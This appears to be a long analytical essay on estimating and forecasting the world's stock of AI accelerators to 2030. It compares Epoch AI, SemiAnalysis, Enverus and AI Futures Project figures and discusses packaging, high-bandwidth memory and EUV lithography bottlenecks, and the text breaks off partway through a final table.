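Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind's interval is wider, from 1 to 2.5 million,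 because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

Adding the number of chips companies own to the number they use would count many chips twice. A TPU that Anthropic rents from Google counts toward Google's total in a dataset of chip owners and toward Anthropic's in a dataset of chip users. A single company's total also depends on definitions. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including those chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

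### Open data and commercial models

Chip companies and investors often pay for more detail. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 chip designers, more than 85 products and over 60 buyers, with quarterly history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. For each product, SemiAnalysis estimates how many chips companies could make by adding up wafers, packaging orders and planned memory production. It measures demand separately by tracking actual shipments, and a gap between the two counts may be an early sign of a shortage. Epoch AI works mainly from revenue and uses component supply only as a cross-check.

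The commercial model is better for anyone who needs figures on a particular product or supplier, but SemiAnalysis sells it only to institutions, so outsiders can't trace a figure to its inputs. Epoch AI publishes its assumptions, much of its code and, where it can, confidence intervals. It also publicly explained its Trainium2 error. This openness makes its data more useful in a policy debate, where opponents will want to check the numbers.

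Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for several Nvidia prices, the timing of Trainium production and its main estimate of Huawei's newest chip. If the two agreed on Huawei, for example, that would add little confidence.

### Retired and idle chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out or that owners have replaced. The omission matters little while sales grow so quickly. The dataset's median estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so scrapping every chip from those two years would have removed only 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Retirement would matter much more if sales levelled off, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the total.

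Chips waiting for installation make a bigger difference. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before they reach a data centre. A steady delay lowers the number of operating chips at any date without changing its growth rate by much. These datasets don't measure how busy the installed chips are.

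### How fast the total is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI described the earlier figure as growth in total capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales, so both figures measure growth in new sales.

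The growth estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

The earlier figure may also be a little too high. AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the dataset only in 2024, and Epoch AI considered them too small to affect the trend, at less than 10% of production. But by the dataset's January 2026 medians, they made up about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share in earlier years, the fitted growth rate would fall to about 3.

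The total stock grows at a different rate from new sales whenever sales growth has recently changed. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. If sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow as follows:

| | Sold during the year (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
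| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 136 | 2.6-fold |

The stock grows faster than sales at first because the rapid growth of earlier years left it small compared with current sales. The two rates then converge. The 2.6-fold growth Li found for the year to mid-2026 fits this pattern. Applying the old 3.3-fold rate to the stock at the end of 2025 would instead give 218 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, 60% more than in the table.

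Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

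## Projecting chip production for the next one to three years

Forecasters can project chip output one to three years ahead from the supply of components, because most of the factories that will make those components are already running or under construction. Sales figures show only how many chips factories have already made.

### The scarcest component sets the total

An accelerator needs processor silicon, packaging and memory in amounts that its design fixes, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The number of chips that factories can finish is therefore:

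**chips = the smallest of (logic wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip) and (memory ÷ memory per chip)**

The component whose supply is enough for the fewest chips limits production. The amounts needed per chip have to account for both wafer and packaging yield, and a failed package also wastes the processor and memory inside it.

Take an invented but realistic accelerator with two processor dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. A logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work. A packaging wafer holds 15 packages, of which 95% work. One finished chip then uses 2 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.05, logic wafers. The same arithmetic for the other components gives the following:

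| | Supply in one quarter | Used per finished chip | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 120,000 wafers | 0.050 wafers | 2.39 million |
| Packaging | 150,000 wafers | 0.070 wafers | 2.14 million |
| Memory | 500 million gigabytes | 303 gigabytes | 1.65 million |

Memory supply limits the industry to 1.65 million chips. If TSMC doubled its packaging capacity, it could package 4.28 million, but the industry would still make 1.65 million and more than 60% of the packaging capacity would go unused. Doubling the memory supply instead would raise output by only 30%, to 2.14 million, because packaging would then become the limit.

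Higher packaging yields raise output whichever of the three components is scarce, because they waste less of each. Raising the yield from 95% to 98% would add about 3% to output in this example. But TSMC has little left to gain, because its yields had already passed 98% by May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

### Epoch AI's estimates of supply and use

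For its AI Chip Components dataset, Epoch AI runs this model in reverse. It starts with the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, works out how much of each component they used, and compares the result with world supply. The closer use comes to supply, the more likely the component was limiting production.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue. The leading AI chips of these years used two successive generations of TSMC's manufacturing technology, the 5-nanometre (5 nm) and 3 nm processes. In the last quarter of 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At an estimated $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity, so the world total was about 445,000. SemiAnalysis estimated TSMC's total at 385,000, and Epoch AI's estimates were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's throughout 2025.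 Epoch AI uses the same price for every quarter, which may explain the difference.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. It assumes steady growth in between. It measures memory in dollars, using Micron's estimates that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split those totals into quarters, it mostly divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

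On the demand side, Epoch AI allows for manufacturing lags. It assumes that a chip uses packaging and memory about eight weeks before it is sold, and that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale. It therefore counts two thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's sales towards the previous quarter. Without this shift, a forecaster would compare growing sales with capacity that TSMC added too late to produce them, and would underestimate the shortage.

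Unsold chips use up components too, but a calculation based only on sales misses them. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI converts the AI chip portion into units by dividing it by the estimated production cost per chip. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. Their memory would have been enough for about 340,000 B300s. Nvidia had also written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States restricted their export in April 2025.

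Epoch AI's results are close to some outside estimates. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is larger for Google's use in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan at 96,000. Part of the agreement is less independent than it looks, because the trade site SemiWiki supplied both capacity figures for the model and market shares for checking it. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual totals than in its quarterly figures, which depend heavily on the assumed lags and on when Nvidia built up its inventory.

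### From packaging to memory

The four designers' share of world supply shows how the constraint moved:

| | Late 2024 (Q4) | Early 2025 (Q1) | Late 2025 (Q4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 during 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit as Nvidia switched to chips that use much more of it. Nvidia's HBM use nearly tripled in a year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market only doubled. American export controls cut off Chinese buyers of HBM, which left more for the four designers.

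The other 16% of packaging in late 2025 includes chips from other designers and errors in the estimate as well as unused lines, so a share below 100% doesn't prove that capacity was idle. Supply also differs between types of packaging. In mid-2025, trade reports described inventory building up in CoWoS-S, the simpler version, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell chips need was still in short supply.

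Epoch AI's two published figures for the four designers' share of packaging in 2025, over 90% in one analysis and 80–85% in another, seem to conflict. The lower range describes the months after TSMC's expansion, while the higher figure covers the whole year, including the very tight first quarter. The components dataset gives 87% for the full year, and much of the remaining gap between that and the over-90% figure probably comes from the choice of dates. The over-90% analysis counts capacity from about eight weeks before the start of the year, when TSMC had less of it, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The dataset uses the calendar year, which gives about 645,000. Use of 560,000 wafers would be 87% of the larger total and 93% of the middle of the smaller range.

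The four designers' combined spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion:

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Circuit boards and other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Memory's share of component spending rose from 55% to 60%. But a component's cost is a poor guide to whether it limits production. Packaging made up only 18% of component spending in 2024, when it became the main constraint. A forecaster who estimated production by dividing a budget by the cost of a chip would have missed that shortage.

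### Why 3 nm wafers became scarcer

Logic wafers were a looser constraint in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for 10% to 12% of advanced logic in 2025, depending on the estimation method. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

That share is low partly because it combines the 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5 nm family, but the company moved to 3 nm, which had a smaller supply, for Rubin. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If all of them had been 3 nm wafers, they would have taken about 27% of that year's 3 nm supply instead of 10% of the combined total.

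The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce reports in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) that AI chips moved to 3 nm in late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and computer processors had left it for 2 nm, so they had to compete for manufacturing capacity. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC, and designers usually settle on a process one to three years in advance, so few could switch manufacturer in time. The growing use of AI agents has also increased demand for ordinary processors in data centres. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said these processors use the same leading-edge technologies as accelerators, and that TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers between them.

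### The AI 2027 production forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI companies automate most of their own research within a few years. In *Compute Forecast*, published with it in April 2025, Romeo Dean projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied 1.35-fold annual growth from better chips by 1.65-fold annual growth from more chips.

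To estimate the improvement in chips, Dean compared the H100 with Nvidia's planned Rubin chip, which he expected to be six times as fast and to use about 2.4 times as much processor silicon. Performance per area of silicon would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year, in line with a historical trend that Epoch AI had measured. Dean counted production in H100-sized areas of silicon, so the extra silicon in a larger chip counts as more production rather than as an improvement in the chip.

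| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The performance figure for 2027 is slightly above the trend value of 2.2. Dean thought that by then AI companies would be using AI to design their own specialised inference chips.

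The factor of 1.65 is based on packaging and memory capacity. Both had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to increase packaging 1.6-fold a year and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both would beat those figures and assumed capacity would double each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his forecast is close to what the suppliers expected.

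Dean gave packaging and memory the same growth rate, so he didn't have to determine which of them limits chip production. His component model therefore reduces to a single growth rate, and his analysis of suppliers mainly serves to justify it. That rate depends heavily on his adjustment of 1.2, which is a judgement. His figures imply that chip production grows about 4.5-fold in three years. With an adjustment of 1.1 it would grow 6-fold, and with 1.4 only 2.9-fold.

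The forecast also has no separate term for the amount of memory on each chip. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and two dies, each about the size of an H100. That is 144 gigabytes per die, compared with 80 on the H100. The two chips are about three years apart, so memory per die grew about 1.2-fold a year. That growth would account for Dean's whole adjustment for memory, leaving none of it for manufacturing difficulty.

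Dean assumed that wafers would not limit production until after 2027, when they would slow the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. He reasoned that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines in 2023, and that some of those lines had been running at only 70% of capacity. This is the weakest of his assumptions about supply, because he treats the two processes as one pool and does not consider that other customers might fill the spare capacity first.

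### How companies get around a shortage

Chip designers can sometimes relieve a shortage without waiting for new factories. The simplest way is to outbid other buyers, which works best for logic wafers because AI accelerators use so few of them. A designer whose share of the supply rises from 10% to 15% gets 50% more wafers, even if total production stays the same. The four designers had much less room to do this with HBM in late 2025, when they were already using 97% of it and mostly had only each other to outbid. Memory companies can move production from ordinary memory to HBM, but that makes phones and computers more expensive.

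Suppliers also differ in how they set prices. Wei said that TSMC avoids sudden large price increases because they could drive customers out of business. Designers who want more of its wafers therefore have to negotiate for them, often years ahead. TrendForce reported that Nvidia saw the shortages coming and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and the special glass fibre for circuit boards. Google was slower to secure some components, and shortages held back its growth.

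According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to prepay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. These deals matter to a forecast of total output only if they lead a supplier to build capacity it would not have built otherwise. A deposit that only reserves existing capacity changes which company gets the chips, so it can still matter to a forecast of one developer's computing power.

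Designers can also change the chip to need less of the scarce component. HBM stacks often contain 12 layers of memory, and some customers plan to use stacks of eight. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix described this on an earnings call as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Newer memory dies hold more data, which makes up for much of the lost capacity.

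In the earlier example, using eight layers of the same dies would cut the memory on each chip from 288 to 192 gigabytes. Output would rise from 1.65 million chips to 2.14 million, at which point packaging would become the limit. The industry's arithmetic capacity would grow by 30%, but the total memory on its chips would fall by 14%. A forecaster counting in H100-equivalents would record a large gain, although the capacity to run agents with long contexts might grow much less or even shrink.

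Finally, designers can have their chips packaged elsewhere. Intel sells a packaging technology called EMIB, and the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL have taken orders that TSMC couldn't handle. Wei welcomed the competition, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and sells more of them when someone else can package the chips.

### The constraints in late 2026

All three components were scarce at the end of 2026, and memory looked the scarcest. SK Hynix reported an operating profit margin of 80% for the third quarter, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. The company described its memory production as effectively sold out through 2029 and expected the shortage to last until 2030. A year earlier, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*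 (The Korea Times, 2025) had reported that production was sold out through 2026 and that HBM would still be tight in 2027.

These statements come from a company that benefits when buyers fear a shortage. SK Hynix's claim to be "sold out" also includes capacity still under negotiation, since signed long-term contracts covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Buyers may also ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of it. Wei made this point about TSMC's customers in July, saying he believed each was honest about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". SK Hynix's long-term contracts include deposits, which should discourage over-ordering.

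The move to shorter memory stacks is better evidence, because it reflects what customers do. A designer gains nothing by spreading its memory over more accelerators if it can't get the wafers or packaging to build them. So memory was probably the binding constraint for the companies making this change, reportedly including Nvidia.

Other chip designers may have faced a different bottleneck. In January 2026, TSMC's managers called the supply of its wafers the main bottleneck for AI, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, Wei said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Both claims can be true during a memory shortage, since each designer has its own contracts and may run out of a different component. The model in which the single scarcest input limits total output describes an industry where companies share components freely. When they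 don't, total output is lower than the model predicts, because one company's spare packaging can't be combined with another's spare memory.

TSMC has been expanding packaging quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Epoch AI had used 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, equipment for these lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so decisions made in early 2027 could still affect output that year. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* noted that TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20%. If packaging makes up the same share of a chip's component costs as in 2025, a 20% increase would add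 only about 3% to those costs, so it would hardly reduce demand.

Logic capacity takes longer to build. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm wafers made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). If wafers brought in about 85% of the company's total revenue, Epoch AI's method gives roughly 650,000 3 nm wafers, over 60% more than at the end of 2025, though part of that increase may reflect higher prices. But Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple still had most of the advanced capacity, while Amazon was gaining some at 3 nm.

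TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which is faster than building a factory. Its second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3 nm plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Neither plant will add much output in 2027. For memory, SK Hynix plans to finish the shells of new factories early and install equipment as demand becomes clearer, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This shortens the lead time while limiting the company's losses if demand falls.

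If packaging capacity grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later and 200,000 at the end of 2027, its 2027 average will be 1.65 times its 2026 average. With chips improving 1.35-fold, packaging would allow production of computing power to grow roughly 2.2-fold in 2027, compared with annual sales growth of 2.5-fold since 2024. Production would then be about 11% below that trend after one year, which is well within the uncertainty of the capacity reports.

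Memory could make a larger difference. SK Hynix expects the market for DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, to grow by only about 25% in 2027. For memory to keep up with packaging, suppliers would have to shift more of their production to HBM, or designers would have to put less memory on each chip.

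## Projecting production to 2030 and beyond

Chip output in 2030 depends largely on factories and machines that companies have yet to build. A longer-range forecast therefore has to model how fast companies can build chip factories, how fast ASML can make the lithography machines for them, and whether anyone will pay for it all and find enough electricity.

### How long each step takes

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for more computing power as its total investment grows:

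| What the developer needs | Total investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

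Data centres can be built faster than chip factories. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Amazon had built some data centres in eight months and estimated that a chip factory takes two to three years to build. Epoch AI's longer estimate for chip factories also includes permits and other preparation.

These delays helped cause the memory shortage of 2026. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. According to Patel, the AI industry's growing need for memory took about a year to raise prices, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. Because construction takes two years, the new factories won't add much output before late 2027 or 2028.

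### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects the main constraint to move to EUV lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. To estimate how many chips those machines could make, he starts with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. **Wafers.** A gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory.
2. **EUV passes.** An EUV machine exposes each 3 nm wafer about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
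3. **Machines.** One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.
4. **The world's stock.** Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700.

Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Patel counts only the power that servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20–30%.

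This ceiling assumes that every EUV machine works for AI, which Patel says won't happen, since phones and computers need the same machines. If AI gets 30% of EUV capacity, the ceiling falls to 60 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of the full ceiling but 87% of the 60-gigawatt one.

Money alone can't raise the limit quickly. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily pay more for the machines. But ASML relies on a network of more than 10,000 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine, with a small, highly specialised staff. ASML then tests each finished machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

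ASML has nevertheless expanded its plans since the interview. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 machines. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that in October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said even this would not fully meet demand in either year. The company was looking for ways to expand further, and some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reported that JPMorgan analysts also said ASML was aiming for more than 110 machines in 2028.

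ASML's expansion would reach Patel's 2030 production rate two years early, but it raises the 2030 ceiling much less than that might suggest:

| | Machines at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, all for AI | Gigawatts a year, 30% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 | 60 |
| 110 machines a year from 2028 | 755 | 215 | 65 |
| 30% growth every year to 2030 | 860 | 245 | 74 |

The last two rows start from 275 machines at the end of 2025. Chipmakers use EUV machines for ten years or more, so a year's deliveries add only a fraction to the number in use. In the last row, ASML makes almost three times as many machines in 2030 as in 2026, but the ceiling is only 23% above Patel's.

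Two of Dylan Patel's simplifications probably make the ceiling too low. He ignores improvements in the machines, although ASML is doubling the power of their light source, which lets them expose wafers faster. He also leaves out older factories that don't use EUV. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips in those factories on the 7 nm process, and Dylan thought this might happen if demand became extreme. But each of those chips would be less powerful, so a model would have to run on more of them and lose time passing data between them.

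Gigawatts are also a poor unit for this ceiling, because they depend on how much power each chip draws. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Patel says designers could double that figure with better cooling, perhaps for only 20% more performance. The same EUV machines would then produce twice as many gigawatts of chips but only 1.2 times as much computing power.

### Why Enverus expects much less

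The energy data company Enverus also uses EUV capacity to forecast chip production but gets a far lower result. Its base case, given in *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), is 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. It expects most of the growth to come from new machines, because other customers have already reserved the existing capacity.

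Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts and Enverus's base case of 25 differ mostly because they assume different AI shares of EUV capacity. With Enverus's 30% share, Patel's method gives 60 gigawatts, still 2.4 times Enverus's base case.

The two forecasts probably measure power differently. Enverus puts production in 2023 at 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the industry sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023 combined, which would draw 1.1 gigawatts at the H100's rated 700 watts. Enverus therefore seems to count only the power of the chips, while Patel counts whole servers. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 1.4 times the rated power of its GPUs. At that ratio, Enverus's 25 gigawatts would be about 35 gigawatts by Patel's measure.

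Timing could account for some of the remaining difference. Machines that ASML delivers during 2030 will make few chips that year. Counting only those delivered by the end of 2029, about 600 in Patel's projection, lowers his 60 gigawatts to 52. The top of Enverus's range converts to 49 gigawatts. Enverus's base case may also allow for shortages of other inputs, since the firm considers packaging the main constraint in the near term.

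The base case of 35 gigawatts of worldwide production in 2030 still looks low. Patel said that American data centres alone were adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so the base case implies growth of less than 15% a year, even though ASML's customers keep asking for more machines.

### The AI Futures Project's lower forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast in April 2025 that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. This is total installed capacity, so it isn't comparable with Patel's and Enverus's annual figures. An early version of Europe 2031's compute forecast used the group's newer estimate of 300 gigawatts and extended it to 373 gigawatts in 2031.

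Europe 2031 attributes the slower growth mainly to limits on EUV production. Annual capacity growth had been 3.4-fold, slowed to about 2.2-fold, and should slow to 1.25-fold by 2031. The average growth rates differ less than the two totals do. From about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, capacity has to grow 1.58-fold a year to reach 300 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and 1.71-fold a year to reach 435 gigawatts.

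Europe 2031 checks its total of 373 gigawatts against Patel's ceiling. It calculates that the world's EUV machines could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if they made nothing else. Half of that is 390 to 430 gigawatts, so Europe 2031 considers its total safely within reach. That conclusion depends on AI getting half of EUV capacity. At Enverus's 30%, the machines would make 234 to 261 gigawatts, which brings the total to at most 291 with the 30 gigawatts that already exist. Reaching 373 would take about 40% of EUV capacity on average over the six years, roughly double AI's share in 2025. Extra machines from ASML would lower that percentage a little.

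The 300 gigawatts was a draft figure that Europe 2031 took from work the AI Futures Project had not yet published. The group's next scenario came out in mid-2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

A lower compute forecast for 2030 doesn't necessarily imply a later forecast for AI capabilities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) predicted that AI progress would slow, partly because training compute would grow more slowly. By November, the group had moved its dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. If that is right, the difference between 300 and 435 gigawatts in 2030 comes too late to affect that date, but it would affect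 how many such systems the world could run afterwards.

### Lead times and cautious investors

Epoch AI argues in its essay that longer lead times will slow the growth of computing power even if no single component runs out. Nobody knows how much money a much larger investment in AI would make, so investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next step. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result, which makes investors wait longer at every step.

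For example, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, so the last project would take only about two years longer than the first, but OpenAI would need five or six expansions to get there, and the extra waits add up to about five years. If lead times grew half as fast, which Epoch AI considers possible, the same calculation would give about 2033.

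Epoch AI discusses several objections. Investors might learn enough from better benchmarks to commit money before a product is on sale. Developers can also shorten the waits by applying for permits before they have the money to build, and by building faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects typically take a year or two. Construction could speed up further if a government treated AI as a national emergency or if AI automated the work.

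Events in 2026 gave the objectors some support. Google was paying deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel, and chipmakers were asking ASML about machines for 2030. These companies were not waiting for returns on one project before starting the next. Patel also estimated that OpenAI's capacity had risen from 0.6 gigawatts to 2 in 2025, would pass 6 by the end of 2026 and would reach 12 a year later. Threefold growth in both 2025 and 2026 would be faster than Epoch AI's trend, though a slowdown to twofold in 2027 would fit its argument. OpenAI's growth is also weak evidence about the whole industry, because a single developer can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the chips.

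### Who would pay

At Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, building 60 gigawatts a year would cost $3 trillion, or about 2.5% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Building 200 gigawatts, the physical limit on production, would cost $10 trillion, or over 8%. Patel put spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion in 2026, including $600 billion from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Spending would therefore have to triple by 2030 to pay for the 60 gigawatts a year that a 30% share of EUV machines could support.

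Some market forecasts are far below the AI Futures Project's 300 gigawatts, which would require 270 gigawatts of new capacity at a cost of $13.5 trillion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) projects that AI infrastructure revenue in 2030 will reach $532 billion for inference and $336 billion for training. At that price, the total would pay for about 17 gigawatts. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects $4 trillion of data-centre spending by 2030. Even if all of it went to AI, it would buy about 80 gigawatts over the whole period.

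Whether investors provide such sums depends on what AI companies earn. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt costs at least $10 billion a year, so renting 300 gigawatts would cost AI companies at least $3 trillion a year for computing power alone. In March 2026, he estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at $20 billion, growing by several billion dollars a month. But in October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

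Investors' confidence can change quickly. Patel says shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell in late 2025 because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered. Those doubts eased after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

A fall in share prices has little immediate effect on production, because chipmakers have already sold most of their near-term output and started on the next factories. But suppliers may respond by postponing later factories, as memory companies did after their losses in 2023, which led to a severe shortage about three years later. A similar decision in early 2027 would reduce output around 2030, even if demand had recovered by then.

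### The 2024 report on scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked how large a single training run could become by the end of the decade. It gave a central estimate for each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
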